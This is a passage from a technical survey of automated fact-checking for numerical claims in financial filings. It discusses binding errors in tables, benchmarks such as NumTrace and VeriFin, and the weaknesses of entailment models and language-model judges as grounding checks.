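Now 1,750 is directly beside "Asia", so a check that looks for the number near the name would pass the wrong claim about Asia's revenue.

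Headers that span several columns also cause problems. If "2024" sits above both a revenue column and a profit column but the converter keeps it only above the first, the profit column loses its year. Guo and colleagues tried three ways of extracting tables for their financial checker. The first, based on text patterns, failed on merged cells, and the second, which used simple rules to detect columns, failed on headers with several levels. They built the third after studying 50 failures. When they ignored table structure while splitting documents into passages, 23% of citations to table cells pointed to the wrong place.

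Units and footnotes can get separated from the numbers they apply to. *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (2026) includes a table from a mining company's sustainability report in which the caption gives the unit, megalitres, and carries a footnote mark. A program that stores only the rows would lose both. A number also gets separated from its note when the row refers to "Note 12" and the note ends up in the next passage.

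Agand's system adds the last 300 characters of each passage to the start of the next, so that a phrase such as "in millions" can carry over. This helps only if the unit is within those 300 characters, and in a long table the heading can be much further back. The system also uses the table's indentation to build a full path for each row, such as "Assets > Current Assets > Inventory", which distinguishes rows that share a vague label like "Other". If a row contains "per share", the system ignores the table's general scale, since earnings per share are in dollars even when the rest of the table is in millions.

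### NumTrace

*NumTrace*, the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues described earlier, has 540 questions that draw on 2,163 documents from the SEC's filing database. Of the questions, 120 are about financial statements, 200 about deferred pay owed to executives, and 220 about investment managers' shareholdings reported on Form 13F.

The three agents used Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each one searched the filings, copied out the lines it needed, chose formulas for any calculations and wrote a short report with citations. A program then gave each number up to three separate verdicts:

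- Value: the digits and arithmetic match the source.
- Binding: the number belongs to the entity, concept, period, unit and scope in the claim.
- Support: the cited source is authoritative and backs both the number and its binding.

The Point72 answer described earlier (256 shares instead of 2,854,645) passes on value but fails on binding, for both entity and scope. It also fails on support, because the cited row doesn't show a group holding. The mistake began when the agent copied the wrong row, before it did any calculation.

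The main measure is the share of scored claims that pass on value and fail on binding:

*r* = (1/*N*) Σ *V*ᵢ(1 − *B*ᵢ)

*N* is the number of scored claims. *V*ᵢ is 1 if claim *i* passes on value and 0 if it doesn't, and *B*ᵢ is defined the same way for binding. A claim therefore adds 1 to the sum only if its value is right and its binding is wrong.

The two pass rates alone don't determine *r*. Suppose 90 of 100 claims pass the value check and 90 pass the binding check. If the same 10 claims fail both, *r* is 0. If 10 claims fail only the value check and another 10 fail only the binding check, *r* is 10%.

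These are the results for each agent by type of filing, as percentages of scored claims:

| Agent | Filing | Scored claims | Value passes | Binding passes | Support passes | Right value, wrong binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Financial statements | 338 | 98.5 | 98.2 | 96.2 | 1.8 |
| | Deferred pay | 693 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 1.0 |
| | Form 13F | 423 | 97.9 | 81.8 | 79.4 | 18.2 |
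| GPT | Financial statements | 280 | 99.6 | 99.3 | 97.5 | 0.7 |
| | Deferred pay | 680 | 99.1 | 99.7 | 98.7 | 0.3 |
| | Form 13F | 387 | 97.7 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek | Financial statements | 335 | 91.6 | 92.5 | 81.5 | 5.4 |
| | Deferred pay | 741 | 98.4 | 93.7 | 90.4 | 6.2 |
| | Form 13F | 492 | 92.9 | 65.4 | 57.3 | 34.3 |

Across all three agents, 547 claims failed at least one verdict, but only 105 failed on value. A checker that used only the value verdict would have passed the other 442, so its *f* would be about 0.81.

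Some of these errors are wrong answers rather than mislabelled numbers. If an agent does correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs, its claim passes the value check but fails the binding check. Claims with the right value but the wrong binding make up 82% of Claude's failing claims, 77% of GPT's and 68% of DeepSeek's. Without the failures caused only by such results, the shares are 72%, 62% and 54%.

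Comparing answers with a list of correct values would catch most of the binding errors, but in 37 cases the agent gave the correct value and took it from the wrong place, usually the wrong year. For example, one agent answered a question about a 50% limit at Apple in fiscal 2022 by citing the fiscal 2024 document, and the limit was the same in both years.

#### Group holdings

The agents did worst on the combined holdings of an investment manager and its affiliates. Only 41.9% to 48.5% of these claims passed on binding, compared with 87.8% to 100% for questions about a single manager's position on the same form. To get a group total right, an agent has to work out which affiliates' rows to include, using a column that names other managers.

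Group questions make up 11% of the benchmark but produced 172 of the 394 claims with a right value and a wrong binding. In half of those, the agent gave one filer's position as the group total. For instance, Claude gave Jennison Associates' 23,240,649 Broadcom shares as the total for the whole Prudential group, which held 28,526,203.

These rates are uncertain. When Zhu and colleagues resampled the nine groups, the 95% interval for Claude's binding pass rate ran from 28.6% to 68.1%. Missing evidence also explains some of the errors on Form 13F. In a separate test with six standard searches per question, the searches found all the evidence needed for 57% of the benchmark's questions, but only 10% of those about a manager's three largest positions.

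#### Errors in the scorer

Zhu and colleagues examined 224 of Claude's failures under an early version of the scoring program and found that 172 were scoring errors. The program misread periods written as free text, for example. Fixing these problems raised Claude's binding pass rate from 70.8% to 93.8% without any change to its answers. In a new sample of 78 failures, only 2 were scoring errors.

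A financial analyst then checked 360 claims against the filings. With the sample weighted to represent all scored claims, about 5% of the binding passes and about 20% of the binding failures were wrong. These errors partly cancel out, so the analyst's overall binding pass rate (88.0%) was close to the scorer's (90.6%). Value failures were much less reliable, since the analyst judged the value to be correct in 26 of the 31 sampled. Real copying errors are therefore probably even rarer than the results suggest.

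The scorer was too lenient on group holdings. The analyst rejected 11 of its 14 binding passes in the sample but overturned only 1 of its 59 failures. The analyst had seen labels from two language models before judging each claim, which may have influenced the results.

The scorer also skipped 36.8% of Claude's claims, 20.8% of DeepSeek's and 4.3% of GPT's, mostly because the cited source had no number it could trace. Of Claude's 2,301 claims, 90 had the right value but the wrong binding and 847 weren't scored, so the true share with this error could be anywhere from 3.9% to 40.7%. The agents also declined to answer at different rates, and Zhu and colleagues don't rank them.

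### Matching on all the fields

A binding check compares what the claim's number refers to with what the source's number refers to. These are the fields for "Asia's 2024 revenue was $1,750 million" and for the cell that contains 1,750:

| Field | Claim | Cell |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Northfield Ltd | Northfield Ltd |
| Concept | Revenue | Revenue |
| Period | 2024 | 2023 |
| Unit | $ millions | $ millions |
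| Scope | Asia | Europe |

The claim fails on period and scope. A check that omitted those two fields would pass it.

Looking up a value by its fields is safer than searching for the claimed number. The program looks up Northfield's Asian revenue for 2024, finds 1,740, and then compares it with the claim. This also removes most chance matches, because the claim is compared with only one value. In the earlier example, a random three-digit number would match a given value 0.1% of the time, or about 1.2% of the time with a 1% tolerance if the value is near 500.

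The program still has to identify the fields correctly. For claims about specific values, Guo and colleagues extract the value, unit, period and entity and match them against table cells. Their list doesn't include the quantity being measured, such as net profit, so the check relies on an earlier step to find the right evidence. That step had an F1 score of 87.2% in their tests. If it retrieves the row for operating profit when the claim is about net profit, all four extracted fields can still match.

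Agand's system uses a looser test for facts that a language model extracts from text. It first looks for the supporting quotation, or just its number, in the passage. It then requires at least 30% of the important words in the metric's name to appear in the same passage. This stops a model from attaching a real number to an invented metric, but it doesn't check that the number belongs to that metric. A model could extract "2024 revenue: $4.3 billion" from the Northfield sentence, and the fact would pass because the number and the word "revenue" both appear there, even though $4.3 billion is the 2023 figure.

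### Tagged financial data

Companies that file with the SEC attach machine-readable tags to many of their numbers in a format called XBRL. A tag records the reporting company, the accounting concept, the period and the unit. A checker can then look up a value without interpreting the table's layout.

Tags can distinguish amounts that look almost the same in text. One question in *NumTrace* was how much of ExxonMobil's debt was due within a year. An agent answered $4,892 million, which was only the long-term debt due within a year. The total was $4,955 million because it also included $63 million of bank loans. The long-term amount and the total have different tags.

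However, tags don't cover everything. Form 13F tables use a different format, and the deferred-pay tables in *NumTrace* mostly have no tags. Zhu and colleagues also warn that companies sometimes choose incorrect or overly broad tags. A missing tag also doesn't prove that the company left out the number.

XBRL has no single field for scope. Companies can add "dimensions" to a tag to show, for example, which region a figure covers, but Zhu and colleagues used only figures for the whole company. A checker limited to those figures could confirm Northfield's total revenue but not its revenue in Asia.

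Even with good tags, whoever builds the check has to make decisions. *NumTrace* used 216 rules to produce its reference answers, and 194 of them were the researchers' choices, such as whether long-term debt includes the part due within a year. Other reasonable choices would change some of the answers.

The agents in *NumTrace* read the filings as plain text, so the paper doesn't test whether tags would help them. They did about as well on deferred pay, where most tables have no tags, as on financial statements.

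### Recomputing derived figures

Many claims give totals, differences or ratios that the source doesn't print. A check that only looks for the number in the source rejects these when they are correct and accepts wrong ones that happen to match another number there. A better check finds the inputs in the source and repeats the calculation.

Guo and colleagues tested their checker on 4,847 claims from 1,200 answers to financial questions. Calculated figures made up 13.8% of the claims and were wrong more often than any other type, at 28.4%. The checker had an F1 score of 90.2% on these claims, compared with 58.4% for FActScore using the same retrieved passages.

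In a separate comparison on 200 of the calculated claims, FActScore caught 57% of the errors and the financial checker caught all of them. Those claims may have been easier than average, because both methods had higher F1 scores on them than on calculated claims overall. The two systems also split claims and find evidence differently, so recomputing the numbers may not explain the whole gap.

Recomputing a figure only works if the program finds the right inputs. In a four-week trial, 24 analysts ran 1,847 queries and reported 27 errors that the checker had missed. About 15 of these were calculated figures whose inputs were outside the passages the search returned. The system is supposed to label claims without evidence "unverifiable", so it may have accepted other evidence instead. The analysts could only report the misses they noticed, so there may have been more.

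#### VeriFin

Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, describe a stricter method that combines XBRL tags with recomputation:

1. A language model reads the question and proposes the figures, period, unit and formula needed to answer it.
2. A program finds the tagged values for that company and period. It takes each value from the tag, even if the language model read a different number.
3. The program looks for an accepted formula in the question, the filing's own calculation rules, a list of standard financial definitions or the filing's text.
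4. A solver, which is a program that tests whether mathematical conditions can all hold together, checks the answer.

The answer passes if

|*f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) − *v*| ≤ *τ*

where *f* is the formula, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the tagged values, *v* is the number in the answer and *τ* is the tolerance. If the program can't establish a value or a formula, it abstains.

One test question asks for Apple's total operating expenses in fiscal 2025, with the total blanked out in the table. The right answer is 34,550 + 27,601 = 62,151 million dollars. The 2024 total, 57,467, is still in the table, so a check that only looks for the answer's number in the source would accept the 2024 total and reject the correct answer.

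Hall and colleagues built a benchmark of 600 questions from the filings of 28 US companies. Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, answered 368 of them correctly. The researchers compared VeriFin with a language-model judge and two earlier methods that also use language models, FinDVer and VerifierFC.

| Checker | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 166 | 87 |
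| FinDVer | about 260 | 34 |
| VerifierFC | about 77 | 27 |
| VeriFin | 304 | 0 |

For VeriFin, *s* is about 0.83 and *f* is 0. For the judge, *s* is about 0.45 and *f* is about 0.38. Among answers that could be scored, VeriFin also accepted no wrong answers from five other models or on two other sets of questions. On the 600-question benchmark alone, it rejected 1,375 wrong answers.

The tests suit VeriFin well, however. Hall and colleagues built the 600 questions from calculation rules in XBRL filings, and VeriFin uses those same rules to find its formulas. VeriFin's list defines 59 metrics, 19 of them specific to FinanceBench, one of the other two question sets. From the third set, TAT-DQA, the researchers kept only questions with matching XBRL data.

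Catching every error also means little when there are few errors to catch. GPT-5.5 got only 3 of the 600 questions wrong. VeriFin rejected 40 of its answers, including all 3 wrong ones, so the other 37 rejections were false alarms.

On the other two question sets, VeriFin gave no verdict for 18% to 51% of questions (FinanceBench) and 20% to 38% (TAT-DQA), depending on the model. In several of these cases, the source contained the values, but the program couldn't connect them to the right financial concepts.

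Some false alarms came from the first step, where a language model interprets the question. In one case, VeriFin checked a correct answer for fiscal 2025 against figures for fiscal 2026. If the answering model made the same kind of mistake, VeriFin could label a wrong answer as supported because it would match the wrong figures. Hall and colleagues didn't observe this.

The tolerance can also cause false alarms. It is half a unit in the last digit that the filing reports, or $0.5 million for figures in whole millions. On the Northfield page, a check with this tolerance would reject "Americas revenue was $1.1 billion" because the table gives $1,140 million.

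### Numbers in prose

In a table, the row and column show what a number refers to, but in prose the reader has to work it out from the sentence. Language models can get this wrong by attaching the number to the wrong thing, time, unit, population, condition or source. Smink studied these mistakes and calls them scoping errors.

In one fact-checking task about bills in the US House of Representatives, the 55 bills sponsored by Democrats were, according to the source, 16% of all the bills that the House passed, and 24 of the 55 could be described as substantive. The model gave the substantive share of the 55 as only 16%, when it was 24/55, or 44%. It copied the 16% correctly and kept to the right group of bills, but changed what the percentage was a share of. A binding check for percentages therefore has to identify both the part and the whole.

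Smink had one person read 79 pieces of reasoning written by a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Task | Reasoning texts | With a scoping error | Error contributed to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking numerical claims | 38 | 17 (44.7%) | 6 of 17 |
| Answering financial questions | 41 | 11 (26.8%) | 9 of 11 |

The sample is small, and stronger models may make fewer of these mistakes. The results also count errors in the model's reasoning, some of which had no effect on the final answer. Reasoning errors matter when the checker is a language model that reasons before giving a label, because a scoping error can lead it to label an unsupported claim as supported.

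Smink also built an automatic detector. It lists the numbers in the reasoning and sorts them by whether they were taken from the source, calculated from it or recalled from the model's knowledge. A language model then judges each number, with different instructions for each type. The detector agreed only moderately with human labels. Using it to choose among several attempts at the same question improved accuracy slightly.

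### Language models that read tables

A language model can compare a claim with a table without a separate step to extract the fields. It can still use the wrong cell, miscalculate, or rely on information from its training instead of the table.

*When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) uses a language-model judge to distinguish misread table data from mistakes in reasoning. Three annotators reviewed 100 of its judgements and on average found 92.67% of them correct. The judge had the correct final answers, which a grounding check normally doesn't have, so it may be less accurate without them.

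A model's prior knowledge can cause errors when a table contradicts familiar facts. In *The Table Says Otherwise*, Wang and Liu (2026) wrote 214 matched questions about original tables and versions with altered facts. Strong models could often look up a single value but became less reliable when they had to combine tables or reason about time. The accuracy gap between the original and altered tables suggests that models sometimes answer from memory. A model that does this while checking claims may label a claim as supported when it is true in the world but contradicted by the table.

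Models can also reject correct claims about tables. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), two language models judged claims that another model had written from data tables. At first, one judge often rejected claims that contained any rounded number, so the researchers changed its instructions. Even then, for 16% of the claims, at least one judge did not label the claim true. In a sample of 100 claims, the usual reason was how the data was presented to the judge.

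Some tables are too large for a model to read. *ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) tested claims about 80 real databases, where the evidence can involve several tables and millions of records, so a checker has to write and run a program to find the answer. More than half of the 30 models tested scored below 55% accuracy, and models also had trouble recognising when the data couldn't settle a claim.

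Entailment models can miss small changes to names. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (2026) used one to score sentences that language models had written from tables. The scores revealed differences that word overlap missed, but a fluent sentence with one entity swapped for another could still score relatively high.

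## Entailment models and language-model judges

Entailment models and language-model judges compare the meaning of a claim with that of its source. They can accept "sales grew by 12%" when the source has "revenue rose 12%", which most text matching would reject. But they also accept some unsupported claims, often for the same reasons as simpler checks, such as shared wording or a number close to the one in the source.

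### How an entailment model scores a claim

An entailment model estimates how likely it is that the claim follows from the source. Many of these models divide their estimate between three classes:

- entailment: the claim follows from the source
- contradiction: the source rules the claim out
- neutral: the source doesn't settle the question

The program labels a claim supported if its entailment probability is at or above a threshold, often 0.5. It must count neutral claims as unsupported. If it flags only contradictions, it will pass "profit rose 12%", because the Northfield page has no profit figures to contradict the claim.

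The threshold trades one kind of error for the other. The scores in this table are invented:

| Claim | Does the page support it? | Entailment score |
|---|---|---|
| "Revenue rose 12% in 2024" | Yes | 0.98 |
| "Revenue rose because of Asian demand" | No | 0.71 |
| "Asia's revenue grew by $260 million in 2024" | Yes | 0.62 |
| "Profit rose 12%" | No | 0.35 |

No threshold labels all four claims correctly. A threshold of 0.5 accepts the unsupported claim about Asian demand. Raising it to 0.8 rejects that claim but also rejects the correct figure of $260 million.

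Benchmarks often hide this trade-off by reporting balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims caught:

balanced accuracy = (*s* + 1 − *f*) / 2

Godbole and Jia compared five checkers from 2024 on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of datasets in which people labelled whether documents supported claims. GPT-4-turbo and a MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters had similar average scores, 76.2% and 77.4%. On the ExpertQA dataset, GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones, so its *f* was 0.47. The MiniCheck model had the same balanced accuracy, but it accepted about 53% of the supported claims and caught about 68% of the unsupported ones, so its *f* was about 0.32. On 9 of the 14 datasets, the share of unsupported claims that the checkers caught was more than 10 percentage points lower than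 the share of supported claims they accepted.

The two checkers also flagged different claims. On 5 of the 14 datasets, they agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged.

### Long sources

Many entailment models can read only a few hundred words at a time. For a longer source, the program usually keeps the highest score from any chunk, so, as noted earlier, one wrong pass is enough. If each of *K* chunks wrongly supports an unsupported claim with probability *e*, and the errors are independent, then

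*f* = 1 − (1 − *e*)ᴷ

With an error rate of 2% per chunk, the false support rate grows quickly:

| Chunks | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims passed | 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% | 55% | 87% |

To keep *f* at 2% with 40 chunks, the model could make an error on only about one chunk in 2,000.

Real errors aren't independent. If the model wrongly accepts a claim when checking it against one chunk, it is more likely to do so with another chunk on the same subject, and it is unlikely to accept the claim when the chunk is about something else. If the errors always fell on the same claims, *f* would stay at 2% however many chunks there were. The true figure is probably between 2% and the figure that assumes independence.

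Godbole and Jia ran the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model on whole documents and then on the same documents split into 500-token chunks. With chunks, the model labeled claims "supported" 6% less often on average. It rejected more of the unsupported claims, but also more of the supported ones.

The likely reason is that chunking splits up evidence that a claim needs together. Godbole and Jia identified claims whose wording matched the whole document better than it matched any single chunk. On 8 of 11 datasets, more than 10% of the labels for these claims changed from supported to unsupported. Changes in the other direction stayed below 5% on every dataset.

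This result doesn't rule out the risk in the calculation. Splitting a document removes context from some supported claims, and each extra chunk gives an unsupported claim another chance to pass. Which effect is larger probably depends on the number of chunks, so developers who check claims against 200-page filings should measure *f* on documents of that length.

Other ways of combining the scores rely less on a single high one. *ORION Grounded in Context* (2025) describes a system that selects the most relevant parts of the source for each claim, then gives more weight to negative results when it combines the scores. A checker in *The Warrant Gap* scores every window of three sentences and keeps both the highest entailment score and the highest contradiction score, so a strong contradiction in one window can overturn a "supported" verdict. The contradiction score doesn't help when the source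 lacks the information needed to support the claim.

### What a judge's prompt decides

Unlike an entailment model, a language-model judge follows written instructions. It can usually read a long document in one piece, and it can write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which helps with claims that need a calculation or a conversion. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives an example in which the document puts the boiling point of water at 212F and the claim puts it at 100C. MiniCheck rejected the claim. A much smaller model that writes out its reasoning accepted it, although the reasoning also contained the false statement that 100C equals 100F.

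Many judges return only a label, not a score, so the wording of the prompt largely replaces a threshold in determining how much support a claim needs. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFASTSCORE*, count a claim as supported only if the evidence directly confirms every detail, including names, dates and places. Under the DailyReport prompt described earlier, a claim passes if a page supports it "fully or partially". If a page confirmed only the revenue figure in the claim "revenue rose 12% and profit doubled", a judge following the strict rule would reject the claim, while one following the DailyReport rule could pass it.

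The form of answer requested can also affect how many inconsistent summaries a model misses. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested four large models from 2024 on summaries in which people had identified the unsupported statements. They asked the models either to say whether a summary was consistent with its source or to list every error in it. In the second case, a program marked the summary as inconsistent if the model listed any errors. The models missed more of the inconsistent summaries when they gave yes-or-no answers. Peisakhovsky and colleagues suggest that having to find every error makes a model analyse the text more thoroughly.

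They found a similar effect when a model gave a yes-or-no verdict first and listed errors only in the summaries that failed. On average, the models found 42% of the errors this way, compared with 57% when they listed errors directly. The errors they reported were more often real (76% compared with 64%), so the yes-or-no step reduced false alarms but led the models to accept more unsupported claims as supported.

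### Word overlap

A claim that copies most of its wording from the source is more likely to pass, even when the part that differs makes it wrong. Godbole and Jia measured overlap as the share of a claim's word pairs that occur in the document, and sorted the claims for each type of task into five groups by overlap. In summaries and long answers to questions, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims with high overlap, so *f* was around 0.5. They also tended to reject supported claims that shared little wording with the source.

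The pattern doesn't prove that overlap itself causes the errors. An unsupported claim that copies most of a source sentence usually differs from it in one small detail, such as "profit" in place of "revenue", and a careful reader could miss that too.

In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) trained a small classifier to predict human labels from surface features such as word overlap, without analyzing meaning. They classed new summaries as easy if the classifier was right and confident, and as hard if it was wrong and fairly confident. All six checkers in the study did worse on the hard summaries.

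The way the groups were defined made some drop likely. Hard summaries have surface features that point to the wrong label, so any checker that gives those features some weight will do worse on them. Summaries that people mislabeled probably end up in this group too.

Ramprasad and Wallace's editing experiments are more direct evidence. When they added a random sentence from the source to a faulty summary, most checkers gave it a higher score, and the increase was often as large as when a person corrected the fault. Adding a fixed phrase with no content also raised the scores from several checkers. GPT-4o-mini, the only language-model judge in the study, was much less susceptible to these edits.

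For language-model judges, these results are now mainly of historical interest. In the 2026 comparison by Răduță and colleagues described earlier, judges separated clean from hallucinated responses far better than text matching did, which would be hard to explain if judges mostly measured overlap. The added-sentence trick works on checks that score a whole summary at once, but if a program splits the summary into claims first, the faulty claim gets its own label and an extra correct sentence can't hide it.

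Small checkers still accept some claims because the wording resembles the source. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a 1-billion-parameter model to check claims and sorted its mistakes by type. On LLM-AggreFact, this overlap error was the most common, occurring in 5.3% of all examples. The next most common, at 4.6%, was failing to combine evidence from several sentences.

Checkers may be able to score well on the LLM-AggreFact benchmark mostly by matching claims to passages. Rao and Callison-Burch had GPT-4o-mini write out its reasoning for 30,400 of the benchmark's examples and studied the 24,100 in which its answer agreed with the dataset's label. Most of the reasoning was finding a passage that matched the claim. Step-by-step checking appeared in only about 0.9% of examples even in the dataset where it was most common. Leaving out the examples that GPT-4o-mini got wrong probably removed many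 of the harder ones, so the full benchmark may require more reasoning than these results suggest. Still, a high score on it is weak evidence that a checker can handle claims that need arithmetic or several pieces of evidence.

#### Partial matches in VeriFastScore

VeriFastScore, the checker that Rajendhran and colleagues built, extracts the claims from a response and labels them in a single step. It checks all the claims against the same pool of search results, which is about 186 short extracts for a typical response. Rajendhran reviewed 401 of the claims by hand and found that 8.5% of the labels were wrong. In 76% of those errors, VeriFastScore had labeled a claim as supported when it was not.

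If the 8.5% applies to all 401 claims, there were about 34 errors, and about 26 of them were false support. Many arose because part of a claim matched the evidence, or because the evidence was on the same topic but concerned a similar entity at another time or place. The prompt's rule that the evidence must confirm every detail didn't prevent this. VeriFastScore learned from an older checker's labels, so it may also have learned that checker's mistakes.

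A checker with an overall error rate of 8.5% can have a higher false support rate. The older checker labelled 59% of the claims in the full test set as supported. If VeriFastScore labelled the same share of the 401 claims as supported, about 11% of those were wrongly labelled and *f* was about 0.14. These figures are rough because they come from one reviewer and 21 responses.

### Numbers

*EQUATE* (Ravichander, Naik and colleagues, 2019) introduced five test sets on quantities, which were already a known weakness of entailment models. In one example, a farmer has 6,048 lambs, each black or white, and 193 are white. The model has to subtract to check the claim that 5,855 are black. In another, a candidate has 48% of the vote with 99.6% of precincts counted, and the claim is that he fails to reach 50%.

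On average, the nine published models that Ravichander and colleagues tested did no better than a program that always gives the most common label. The researchers also built a checker that extracts the quantities and calculates with them. It did 24.2% better than the best entailment model on the numerical tests but 8.1% worse on verbal reasoning.

*Evaluating Numeracy of Language Models as a Natural Language Inference Task* (Mahendra, Spina and colleagues, 2025) tested 49 newer models. Most were fairly good at recognising claims that follow from the source, but had trouble with contradictory and neutral ones. Large language models clearly beat smaller models only on arithmetic, not on comparing numbers or recognising the same number in different forms.

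Poor results on contradictory and neutral claims suggest that a model wrongly labels some claims as supported, but they don't show how often, because the errors can include confusing "contradiction" with "neutral". That confusion lowers accuracy in a three-way test, but a grounding check would label the claim unsupported either way.

Aarnes and Setty (2025) measured this more directly in *NumPert*. They took claims that fact-checkers had rated true, altered the numbers so that the claims no longer matched the evidence, and asked language models whether the altered claims were true. The table gives the share of altered claims that each model accepted, calculated from the accuracies reported for prompts without examples. The last row gives the share of unaltered claims that each model accepted.

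| Change to the claim | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random number of the same length | 11% | 3% | 9% | 21% |
| Number 10% too high, written in words | 14% | 16% | 31% | 43% |
| "About" and a number 40% or 50% off | 6% | 5% | 12% | 32% |
| Range that excludes the right number | 8% | 7% | 18% | 25% |
| Minus sign before a percentage | 67% | 45% | 37% | 75% |
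| Digits hidden behind "#" signs | 80% | 74% | 89% | 89% |
| No change | 76% | 83% | 87% | 85% |

GPT-5 and Gemini caught most wrong numbers in the first four rows. All four models had more trouble with a number 10% too high than with a random number or one that was 40% or 50% off. The change from digits to words may have added to this difficulty. In one case, a model treated the difference between $330,000 and the $300,000 in the evidence as minor.

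The high rates for minus signs and hidden digits are harder to interpret. Models often treated a minus sign as a misplaced hyphen, which can be a reasonable reading of a messy text. The minus-sign rate is also based on only 51 claims. When digits were hidden, models tended to fill in the number from the evidence and then accept the claim. A grounding check shouldn't pass a claim with a missing number, but few real texts contain such claims.

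Aarnes and Setty also added one example of each kind of altered claim to the prompt. With these examples, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that reasons before answering accepted only 12% of the claims with minus signs, down from 41%. It also accepted fewer unaltered claims, 63% instead of 72%, so the examples reduced false support partly by making the model reject more claims of every kind.

In Zhang's 2026 test, described earlier, Claude Opus 4.7 handled altered quantities far better than the existing small checkers did. Older findings about entailment models and numbers therefore need a new test before anyone applies them to current judges. They remain relevant to developers who use small models to save money.

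### Added causes, certainty and scope

The page doesn't mention demand, so it doesn't support the claim that "revenue rose to $4.8 billion because of Asian demand". Sales in Asia could have grown because Northfield raised its prices, bought a competitor or benefited from exchange rates. But Northfield's revenue did rise to $4.8 billion, and Asia contributed $260 million of the $500 million increase, or 52%. A judge that calculates this share may treat it as confirmation of the whole claim.

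The page does support "Asia contributed just over half of the increase in revenue". A judge has to distinguish this arithmetic statement from "because of Asian demand", which is a claim about causes. One way to test this is to ask the judge to quote the words in the source that give the cause. If it can quote only the regional figures, the causal claim is unsupported.

Claims can also become more certain than their source. Ravichander and colleagues include a pair of headlines in which Obama cuts a tax rate to 28% in one and wants to cut it to 28% in the other. A source that describes only what he wants doesn't support a claim that the cut has happened, even though the name and the number match. The same problem arises when "may reduce the risk" becomes "reduces the risk".

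An added superlative can be equally easy to miss. In an example from Peisakhovsky and colleagues, the source reports more than 250,000 sales, and the summary calls this a record even though the source doesn't compare the figure with earlier sales.

Changes in scope extend a finding to more cases than the source covers. The Northfield page supports "revenue rose in every region" but not "revenue rose 12% in every region", because 12% is the growth in total revenue. European revenue rose by 9.7%, and Asian revenue by 17.6%. Both claims share almost all their words with the page, so a checker that relies on word overlap will tend to pass both.

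Human annotators aren't always strict about such additions. In an example from Rao and Callison-Burch, the claim is that reviewers praised a restaurant's fresh, high-quality ingredients, such as shrimp and pork belly. The judge labeled the claim supported, partly on the basis that one review's mention of shrimp "you could really sink your teeth into" suggests freshness and quality. The human label was the same. A checker trained on such labels will learn to accept similar inferences, including some that a stricter reader would reject.

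### True details that the source lacks

A language-model judge may pass a claim that the source doesn't support because the claim matches facts the model learned in training. This was the most common reason for missed errors in the tests by Peisakhovsky and colleagues. In one of their examples, the source reports that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid but doesn't name the asteroid, and the summary adds the correct name, Ryugu.

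To test whether the judge's own knowledge caused these misses, they took true details that GPT-4o had failed to flag and replaced each with a similar but false one, such as a different British city in place of London. GPT-4o then flagged 88.1% of the false details. The source mentioned neither version, so the difference must come mainly from the model's prior knowledge.

Ramprasad and Wallace tested the opposite situation, in which the source contains false information. They had GPT-4o-mini score summaries against Wikipedia articles and altered copies of those articles. The model scored an unsupported summary higher than a supported one in 0.2% of cases when the article was accurate, and in about 3% when the article was altered and the unsupported summary was true. An unsupported summary can also pass a threshold without scoring higher than the supported one, and these rates don't count such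 cases.

Tests that use invented errors can miss this weakness, because a judge can reject false details from memory without checking the source. Tests should also include true statements that the source doesn't contain. The Northfield page describes an invented company, so a judge can't rely on general knowledge and might do better on it than on a page about a famous company.

### Evidence that doesn't support the verdict

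A judge may cite a passage for its verdict, but the passage can fail to support the claim. *The Warrant Gap* measures how often this happens with a score called the Warranted Supports Proportion, or WSP. The warrant is the passage that the judge cites. A separate entailment model then decides whether the claim follows from it:

WSP = ("supported" verdicts whose warrant entails the claim) / (all "supported" verdicts)

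A verdict with no usable warrant counts only in the denominator, so it lowers the score. The study tested three small open models (4 to 9 billion parameters) on four fact-checking datasets. When the models gave a verdict and a citation in one step, WSP ranged from 30% to 69%. In the lowest case, Llama 3.1 8B got 67% of its verdicts right, but the entailment model accepted the warrant for only 30% of its "supported" verdicts.

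The study describes several ways a warrant can fail. It may be about the wrong person or event, or about the right one but with the wrong date, quantity or action. Several passages may each support part of the claim without describing the same event. A passage may also support the claim when read alone but not in context, as when a quotation leaves out the words "found no evidence that".

A low WSP doesn't mean that most "supported" labels are wrong. A judge can cite a poor passage when the source contains a better one, and the entailment model also rejects many good warrants. On two datasets with human labels, 88% of the "supported" verdicts from one-step prompting were correct. The entailment model confirmed 58.5% of the correct ones and 8.2% of the incorrect ones. Together these give a WSP of

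0.88 × 0.585 + 0.12 × 0.082 ≈ 0.52

1 − WSP is 48%, but the share of wrong passes is 12% according to the human labels. The score is therefore more useful for comparing systems on the same data than for estimating how many of their labels are wrong.

SIFT, the study's proposed method, first looks for exact quotations that answer who, what, when, where, why and how. It then checks the quotations against the full claim, because quotations that each match part of a claim may not support all of it. Compared with one-step prompting, SIFT raised WSP in all but one of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, but lowered accuracy in eight of them. Adding another filter usually raised WSP further. Such a filter cannot correct a verdict if the earlier step did not select the right passage.

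### Second checks

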